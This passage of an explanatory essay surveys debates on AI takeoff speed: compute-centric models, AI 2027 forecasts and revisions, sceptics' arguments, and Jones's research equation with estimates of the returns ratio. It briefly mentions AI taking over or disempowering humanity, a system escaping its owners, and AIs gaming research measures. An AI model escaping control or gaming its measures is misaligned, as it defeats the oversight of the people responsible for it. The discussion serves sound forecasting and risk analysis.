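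Yudkowsky expects something close to this. He thinks the first dangerous system will be a research prototype, far more advanced than anything on sale. He cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which shocked specialists even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them. He says only DeepMind knew how to combine so many existing pieces. If he is right, even many competitors won't prevent a jump unless they are nearly as good as the leader.

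### Automating research a task at a time

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), turned the gradual view into a quantitative model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

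In the model, AI capability rises continuously with effective compute. Harder tasks need more effective compute, so AI takes over tasks roughly in order of difficulty. Some of those tasks are research into better algorithms and chips. Automating them makes effective compute grow faster, so AI can take over the next tasks sooner.

A toy version shows how the acceleration builds. Suppose research is divided into five equal blocks of tasks, from easiest to hardest, and developing AI that can do each further block would take a year at the original pace. The first block takes 12 months. AI then does a fifth of the work in almost no time, so research runs 1.25 times as fast and the second block takes 9.6 months. The third takes 7.2 months, the fourth 4.8 and the last 2.4. All five blocks take three years instead of five, and most of the acceleration comes near the end. Waiting for experiments would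 lengthen this time.

Davidson's own estimates depend on how much more effective compute full automation needs and how fast it grows:

| Case | Increase in effective compute needed to go from 20% to 100% | Growth per year | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10-fold | 100-fold | 6 months |
| Median | about 3,000-fold | about 20-fold | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million-fold | about 3-fold | 16 years |

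According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The range from six months to sixteen years shows how little anyone knew about the inputs, and the 20 per cent starting point is arbitrary. Davidson also built no discontinuities into the model, so it can't be evidence that none will occur. It does show that AI could go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it within a few years without a sudden jump.

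### Software, chips and factories

The 2023 model combined improvements in software and hardware. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, separate three feedback loops. AI can improve the software used to train and run AI, improve chip technology, and help produce more chips. They expect AI to automate the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delays, and chip production the longest.

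They describe three possible explosions:

- In a software explosion, better software is enough by itself to keep progress accelerating.
- An "AI-technology" explosion needs better software and better chip designs, but existing factories can make the chips.
- A full-stack explosion also needs AI to expand chip production.

A weak software feedback loop therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. Suppose the returns ratio, r, is 0.8 for software, so that software progress alone would gradually slow. If each doubling of research effort also brings 0.3 doublings of chip performance, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates, though at the slower pace of chip design. Whether the real software figure is above 1 is much disputed.

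Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many countries and industries. A software explosion would probably also be harder for outsiders to notice, since a laboratory could carry it out in data centres it already had.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most detailed story of a fast, staged takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote with Lifland and other colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo had written an earlier forecast of AI up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. He and his coauthors on *AI 2027* stressed that they were highly uncertain.

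In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The group's later forecasts define the stages by what a company would be willing to give up:

- With an Automated Coder, the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- With a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
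- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.
- Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecasters also track a multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up overall AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the scenario reaches a multiplier of 1.7 in about the spring of 2027. Reaching that multiplier requires more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Suppose half of a laboratory's progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods, and AI speeds up only the methods. The methods would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Researchers would need a still larger boost if they also had to wait for experiments.

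The group has changed its dates several times. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had, partly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July.

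Meanwhile, forecast timelines were getting shorter again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they added a method based on coding uplift. The method extrapolates the amount by which uplift exceeds 1, so an uplift of 1.2 becomes 1.4 after one doubling, 1.8 after two and 2.6 after three. They preferred this to extrapolating time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would amount to full automation.

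The largest revision came on November 10, 2026, after METR studied the pace of research inside Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was already making progress there 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4 per cent in even their most aggressive forecast. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

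They estimated these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, puts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Using staff reports of uplift puts it in mid-2028, and using the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can handle puts it in late 2027. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match a multiplier of 1.7, and a later date when they also require a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026.

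The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on the same estimate. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the total acceleration behind that estimate had been anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The forecasters also published in a hurry and couldn't establish why their earlier model had been wrong. Still, they have revised their dates substantially both earlier and later, so they aren't simply defending their original scenario.

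### A forecast from mathematics

Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind, based largely on different evidence. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

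The main reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward.

Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence of AI asking deep mathematical questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that AI research depends less on these abilities than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can matter more than a hundred proofs, whereas AI laboratories mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models better. An AI could find many such methods by persistently trying combinations of known ideas. Patel cites a researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the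 network design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

The argument makes rapid automation of well-defined research more plausible, but testing a training method may require training a model, which takes longer than checking a proof by computer. The forecast is also not fully independent of the AI Futures Project's, because Patel also cites the METR study and thanks one of the scenario's co-authors for help with the essay.

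Other informed people are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Both thought the world needed a plan either way.

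### Why a smooth rise can still be frightening

Continuous progress could still be dangerously fast. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. If research ran at ten times its old pace, five years of progress would fit into six months. That would leave little time to study each system or learn from minor accidents, and a company a few months ahead could gain a great deal of power over the rest.

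Christiano himself is now very worried. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in the same period closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He fears that a laboratory that tried to slow down halfway through would find someone had stolen its models or methods, so he wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect them. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

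Yudkowsky doubts that institutions would make good use of the time a gradual takeoff would give them to prepare. He wrote in 2021 that Covid came in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators still moved slowly and governments didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of their doses. Regulation could also hide the warning signs by keeping capable AI out of most industries, so that the economy looks normal while the systems in laboratories improve rapidly.

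The reply is that a gradual takeoff still gives people something to react to. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that AI would be changing the economy and society well before it surpassed people. Its author thinks a gradual takeoff makes a good outcome more likely overall, though it isn't safer in every respect. The reply gained some support in November 2026, when several prominent forecasters publicly changed their minds within two weeks of METR's study.

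Such a warning is more useful the faster people can act on it. Suppose the multiplier really was 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, and the part above 1 keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months. The multiplier would reach about 3.5 in May 2027 and nearly 10 in November 2027. A government that started work in November 2026 and needed a year to respond would have rules designed for a multiplier of 1.7 when the actual figure was more than five times as high. Agreeing in advance what to do at each level would save some of that year.

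## The case that the feedback stays weak or dies out

Most of today's sceptics accept that AI helps to improve AI. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects a year or more of rapid progress at the leading laboratories but doesn't think it will lead to a fast takeoff. The sceptics doubt different things, and some expect changes that most people would call explosive.

### Many separate pieces

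Robin Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky starts from his view that "intelligence" is a name for a huge collection of useful abilities, such as pricing insurance, welding a seam or scheduling trains, most of which people learned separately. On his account, economies grow mainly through small improvements to these abilities, which people make in many places and then sell or copy, and insights that improve everything at once are rare. To outgrow the rest of the world, a single project would have to find improvements faster than everyone else combined.

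Suppose useful ability is the sum of 1,000 equal pieces, and a laboratory makes ten of them 50 per cent better. Its total ability rises by 0.5 per cent. It could buy other improvements from the firms that made them, but its rivals could buy them too.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which computer copies of human brains do the work and world output doubles about every month. He accepts that growth could be this fast, and denies only that one project would capture it.

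Language models have weakened the first part of his argument. A single training run produces a model that can translate, write code and answer medical questions, because its training text contains knowledge that people across the economy worked out. Methods have also proved quite general. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

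Patel also answers more directly that a laboratory doesn't need to lead in every ability if it leads in AI research, since that ability helps to produce the others. Patel imagines such narrow progress making the whole advance from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in one year.

Whether AI research can supply all the other abilities depends partly on data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. That sounds like Hanson's picture of accumulated content, but the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without being experts in other fields.

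The study used public datasets and covered only pre-training. Running a factory or treating patients may require knowledge that nobody has written down. Hanson's argument is therefore weakest for AI research and stronger for skills people learn only on the job.

### Culture and the pace of science

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" that a brain solves problems only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He noted that some celebrated scientists reported IQs in the 120s, while many people with far higher scores never achieve as much. He concluded that circumstances usually limit people more than brainpower does, and that most human problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. On this view, a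 cleverer AI in the same surroundings would soon face the same limits.

But AI systems can have a rich environment too. A laboratory gives them its code, its past results and its chips, and thousands of copies can share what they find. The comparison of IQ scores also covers a narrow range, since human brains share much the same design. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has access to human culture and still doesn't learn physics. Chollet is right that intelligence needs an environment, but we can't infer from this how much a more capable system could do in the one laboratories already provide.

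His second argument is about science, which he regards as a self-improving system because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help with the next discoveries. Yet he judges that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. Meanwhile, the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years, a rate that would multiply it by 32 to about 100 over a century. He thinks the pace stayed steady because early researchers make the easiest discoveries, large fields are hard to coordinate, and newcomers need ever more training.

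This is good evidence that discoveries get harder, but weaker evidence about AI, because discoveries feed back into human research less directly. A discovery in physics may give physicists a better telescope, but it doesn't make them think faster, and the number of physicists depends on schools and budgets. If AI does the research, a more efficient model lets the same chips run more researchers straight away.

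Whether progress looks linear also depends on how it is measured. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially, while the number of times it had doubled grew roughly linearly. Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so it is unclear which of these patterns it follows. Chollet also gave mathematics as an example of steady progress, but that example looks much weaker now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem.

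### Growth that has to last

The fullest philosophical case comes from Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis in the title is that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad's reasoning has four steps:

1. The hypothesis requires growth that stays fast through many rounds of improvement.
2. That is an extraordinary claim, so the people who make it need very good evidence.
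3. There are reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find, slow parts of a process hold up the fast ones, chips run into physical limits, and large increases in computing power often bring modest gains in performance.
4. The leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis, by David Chalmers in 2010 and Nick Bostrom in 2014, don't overcome these reasons.

The first round of self-improvement isn't enough to tell whether later rounds will bring equally large gains. Suppose the first round makes a system 10 per cent better. If every later round also adds 10 per cent, the system is more than ten times as good after 25 rounds. If each round adds only half the percentage of the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

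Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He argued that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing helped to invent the computer. This comparison covers only a short stretch of the intelligence scale, and Thorstad is right that it can't support growth over several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's overhangs, such as spare computing power, have a similar weakness because a system can use them up only once.

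Thorstad's third step is less secure. As ideas get harder to find, progress slows only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that by the 2010s it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going as it had in the early 1970s, but the industry found them and the law continued. AI could supply extra researchers much more cheaply. Whether it could supply enough depends on the returns ratio, r, which we can't determine by philosophical argument.

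Whether the gains from computing power look modest also depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one. If each tenfold increase in computing power added 400 points, a program's rating would rise in equal steps, while its odds against the original version would rise tenfold each time. The phrase "orders of magnitude more intelligent" is unclear for the same reason, which is a problem for people who expect a sudden leap as well as for Thorstad.

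It is fair to demand extraordinary evidence from someone who is certain of an explosion, as Good was. That demand is less relevant to a government deciding whether to prepare for one, since even a 10 per cent chance could justify a lot of preparation. An AI might also be dangerous without being orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, for example if it were somewhat better than the best experts and ran as a million fast copies. Thorstad makes a good case against confidence in an explosion, but his case that the feedback will die out is much weaker.

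### The strength of today's loop

Ramez Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam is a technologist and science fiction author who predicted early that solar power prices would fall.

Yudkowsky's k must reach 1 for a loop to sustain itself, and today's loop would have a k between 0.1 and 0.2. One unit of improvement would then become 1.11 to 1.25 units in total, so the feedback would add 11 to 25 per cent to what people and new chips achieve by other means, which is useful but far from an explosion.

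The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, summarises its argument in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). Naam argued that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and that each increase in AI capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, so faster progress needs exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. In October, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) added that running large numbers of agents in parallel was unlikely to bring dramatic gains.

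A month later, Naam (2026) gave his most concrete evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 per cent. A projection based on ECI scores put this length at 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

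Part of that gap exists because the best model in the projection wasn't the one the companies had measured. When Naam compared like with like, the projections were still 33 times too high for OpenAI's model and 41 times too high for Google's. The figures from the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times too high for both. He thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because their designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

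Naam answers three objections to the comparison: that ECI scores may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If 15 per cent of the tasks were impossible, an AI would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to meet an 80 per cent standard.

Short horizons also don't rule out a large speed-up, because an engineer can give an AI dozens of 12-minute tasks in a day. Naam's data are much better evidence that AI can't yet run a research project alone than that it adds little to projects people run.

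His claim that progress wasn't accelerating now looks weaker. METR has since concluded that progress at Anthropic sped up and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith counts among the sceptics, also find that AI progress has accelerated, though at a rising cost per unit of progress.

But outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, was about to sell shares to the public, and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Naam calls the redaction irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

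Naam's estimate, even if it was right, describes the loop only as it stood in September. As AI takes over more of the research, each improvement in AI should do more to speed up the next. The loop would become self-sustaining in roughly two to three years if its strength doubled every year, but it would never get there if rising difficulty cancelled out the effect of the extra automation. Naam says he could be wrong, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

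### How far software alone could go

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects very capable AI but doubts that it will come through a "software-only singularity". In the November 27 debate that Patel hosted, he described this as a software explosion that continues for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, and that might fit ten years of progress into six months. He gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years because he doesn't think the evidence supports a higher figure.

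Kokotajlo, who put the chance above 50 per cent, thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI research is fully automated. He expects today's weaknesses, such as needing far more training data than a person does, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

The two forecasts are closer than they look, because an explosion requires several things to happen in turn. Suppose one person gives a 50 per cent chance that AI research becomes fully automatic in time, a 60 per cent chance that progress then accelerates, and a 50 per cent chance that the acceleration goes far. The chance of all three is 15 per cent. Someone who gives each step 80 per cent gets 51 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how moderate doubts about each step can produce a large disagreement about the outcome.

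Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu forecast that AGI would take another three decades. Full automation and AGI aren't identical, but he seems to have brought his forecast forward by well over a decade in 19 months. For 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

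There is little agreement on where software progress would stop. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman questions an estimate of the limit based on Chinchilla scaling, a rule relating a model's performance to its size and the amount of data it learns from. The estimate implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Tillman also discusses methods that help only in very large models, which AI researchers with small experiment budgets might miss. His colleague Tom Davidson doesn't think an intelligence explosion would stop because data ran short or because AI worked well in the laboratory but badly outside it.

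Erdil's caution seems reasonable given how little anyone knows about this limit.

### Slow institutions

Some sceptics focus mainly on what happens after AI becomes more capable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast society changes. This claim is more about AI's impact than its capability, and it could be true even during an intelligence explosion.

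Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had set out the basis for this view a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

Drug development is an example of the bottleneck. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and seven years to test. If AI makes discovery instantaneous, the total falls from eleven years to seven, and no further improvement in discovery can reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They also want society to become more resilient to AI's harms, because they expect highly capable models to be widely available and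 don't think alignment alone will be enough.

They contrast their view with technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. A determinist could reply that a superintelligent system might model the human body well enough to make most trials unnecessary, or persuade regulators to move faster. That is possible, but the reply assumes that AI will become extremely capable, which is the point in dispute.

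A more practical reply is that AI laboratories have few of these bottlenecks. A company doesn't need a clinical trial before using a model to write training code, and its staff are eager to adopt each new version. AI could therefore become far more capable inside a laboratory while hospitals and courts hardly changed. Slow adoption would protect jobs for a while but leave people exposed to a dangerous system that escaped or that its owners misused.

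Kapoor and colleagues make one claim about capability, that there is a "growing chasm" between how AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

Patel replies that AI research has many checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, objects that most of the work is choosing a measure that an AI can't game. The rejected papers support her view for now, though they tested agents working alone. A laboratory could speed up considerably while people still chose the measures.

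### What each sceptic denies

The sceptics' doubts concern four separate claims, and different evidence would count against each:

| Claim | Who doubts it | Evidence that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| The loop accelerates | Chollet, Naam | Progress keeps speeding up while staff and computing power stay fixed |
| It stays in one laboratory | Hanson | One laboratory pulls steadily further ahead, although rivals can copy or buy what others discover |
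| It goes far | Thorstad, Erdil | Software gains continue through many rounds without shrinking |
| It changes the world quickly | Kapoor and colleagues | Hospitals, courts and ordinary firms change almost as fast as the models do |

Some of the sceptics belong partly in another row of the table. Thorstad also doubts that growth would accelerate, and Erdil allows a modest chance that the feedback loop goes very far. Hanson and Kapoor and colleagues could both be right even if AI capability explodes, as long as several laboratories share the gains and institutions are slow to use them. Only the doubts about whether growth would accelerate and how far the loop would go bear directly on whether AI will leap beyond human ability. Both depend on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next.

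## Whether improvements in AI make the next improvements come faster

When AI does AI research, better methods let the same chips do more of it, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. Most attempts to weigh these two effects start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how a whole economy's technology grows.

### Jones's equation

In the version used for AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour. Ord writes it as:

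dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast efficiency rises, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The dispute is about the other two Greek letters.

λ (lambda) describes how well research divides among many people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the progress, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.

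β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples.

A laboratory staffed by people therefore has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4. Each time efficiency doubles, harder problems cut the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.32. To make up for that, the laboratory needs about 74 per cent more researchers, since the square root of 1.74 is about 1.32.

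If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency supplies 100 per cent more researchers. The laboratory needed only 74 per cent more to complete the next doubling in the same time, so that doubling comes sooner. If β were 0.65, the laboratory would need 146 per cent more researchers but still get only 100 per cent more, so each doubling would take longer than the last.

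The algebra gives the same answer. If L equals compute × A, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × compute^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, the exponent of A determines whether growth accelerates. If the exponent is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. This happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1.

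Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than for the returns ratio. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but can differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the returns ratio is 1.25 and the exponent is 1.1. Values of r from different papers are therefore comparable only if the letter stands for the same quantity in each.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates when progress would speed up, using imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The laboratory starts with one researcher, and two papers double its efficiency. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the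 model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

The model assumes that people do none of the research. In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden instead modelled research done by both people and AI, with AI's share of the labour rising as it became more efficient. The model also assumes that the AI researchers grow in number but not in ability, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

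### How slowly the two cases separate

Acceleration and slowdown can look much the same at first. The table compares an accelerating loop, where λ−β is 0.1, with a slowing one, where it is −0.15. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before it in the accelerating loop, and 1.11 times as long in the slowing loop.

| Doublings | Total gain in efficiency | Time if λ−β = 0.1 | Time if λ−β = −0.15 |
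|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4-fold | 12 months | 13 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 26 months | 37 months |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 45 months | 100 months |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 67 months | 383 months |

After two doublings, the cases are only about a month apart, and nobody can measure efficiency accurately enough to detect that difference. Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, but the uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months. A laboratory could fully automate its research and still not know a year later whether the loop was accelerating.

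In the accelerating case, each doubling takes less time than the one before by the same proportion, so the equation implies infinitely many doublings within about 90 months. This is called singular growth, and a real laboratory couldn't achieve it without shortening its training runs to zero.

Ord points out that growth can also accelerate indefinitely without ever reaching infinity. Suppose successive doublings took 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, which is six months divided by one, two, three and four. If the pattern continued, growth would keep speeding up, but the total time would increase without limit. The equation dA/dt = A × log(A) behaves roughly like this. Jones's equation can't produce such growth, but because it is possible, evidence of acceleration alone wouldn't show that growth is singular.

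AI self-improvement can be fast even when each doubling takes longer than the last. In one of Forethought's examples, automated research starts with efficiency doubling in a month, and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson think that pace is very roughly how fast the best AI systems were improving in 2025 from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Progress in the first few months depends mainly on the starting speed, and r matters more the longer the process runs.

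### Estimates of r

People can estimate r before AI does all the research by looking at how past progress responded to human effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional inference that if algorithms have improved faster than research input has grown, the feedback should be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. In the simplest calculation, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

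The most careful attempt to do better comes from Ege Erdil, who now doubts that a software explosion is likely, and two colleagues, all then at Epoch AI. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted versions of Jones's equation that allow for random variation. They obtained these results for software:

| Field | Measure of research input | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
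| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests run per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

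The ranges for the last four fields run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and its basis is weak. Erdil and colleagues got their figure for progress, a doubling every two years, by combining Moore's law with another paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Its estimate is a little over one standard error below 1, which favours a loop that dies out but doesn't rule out one that accelerates. The other four fields have only one overall rate of progress each, so their results depend heavily on the assumptions used to calculate them.

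Stockfish also shows how badly the simple method can go wrong. The program's efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and the number of tests grew 23 per cent, so the simple method puts r at 2.4. That is almost three times the figure from the full analysis, which was below 1. The simple method works well when efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates for a long time, or when λ is large. Neither condition held for Stockfish, where efficiency jumped in 2020 after its developers added a small neural network.

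Even with a good estimate of r, we wouldn't know how quickly progress accelerates, because that depends on λ−β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, ten doublings take 45 months in the example above. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is still 1.25, but ten doublings take 35 months. When research input and efficiency rise together, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β much better than either number alone. In the US productivity data that Erdil and colleagues studied, the two series were so closely correlated that 67 years of data provided only about as much information for this purpose as three independent observations.

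λ matters even more if a laboratory suddenly gains a huge AI workforce. A thousand times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast if λ were 1, but only about 16 times as fast if λ were 0.4, which is close to the Stockfish estimate. Past research offers little guidance, since no field has ever expanded a thousandfold overnight.

Eth and Davidson base their own estimate mainly on the computer vision figure. They raise it by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and scaffolds, because these multiply the gains from better training. They allow up to another factor of two for new capabilities, which efficiency measures only partly capture. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. But past researchers also had more computing power each year to test their ideas, so Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for research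 on a fixed stock of chips.

These adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements, and together they matter as much as the data. The final range runs from 0.5 to 2, which doesn't favour either outcome. Eth and Davidson still think an explosion on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely", but they say nobody can be confident either way. They also expect r to fall eventually, because there must be a limit to what a given set of chips can do.

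Another weakness is the measurement of research input, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill discuss in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Counting papers in one field leaves out useful ideas from other fields, and counting only a laboratory's own staff leaves out what they learn from academics. Suppose efficiency grows 60 per cent a year and the number of researchers in the field grows 40 per cent. The simple method divides the first figure by the second, giving an r of 1.5. If the useful work reaching the field grew 80 per cent a year instead, r would be 0.75, which reverses the conclusion.

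Ho and Whitfill argue that targeted experiments would do more to answer the question than further analysis of the old data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as much of each.

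### Adding up the feedback

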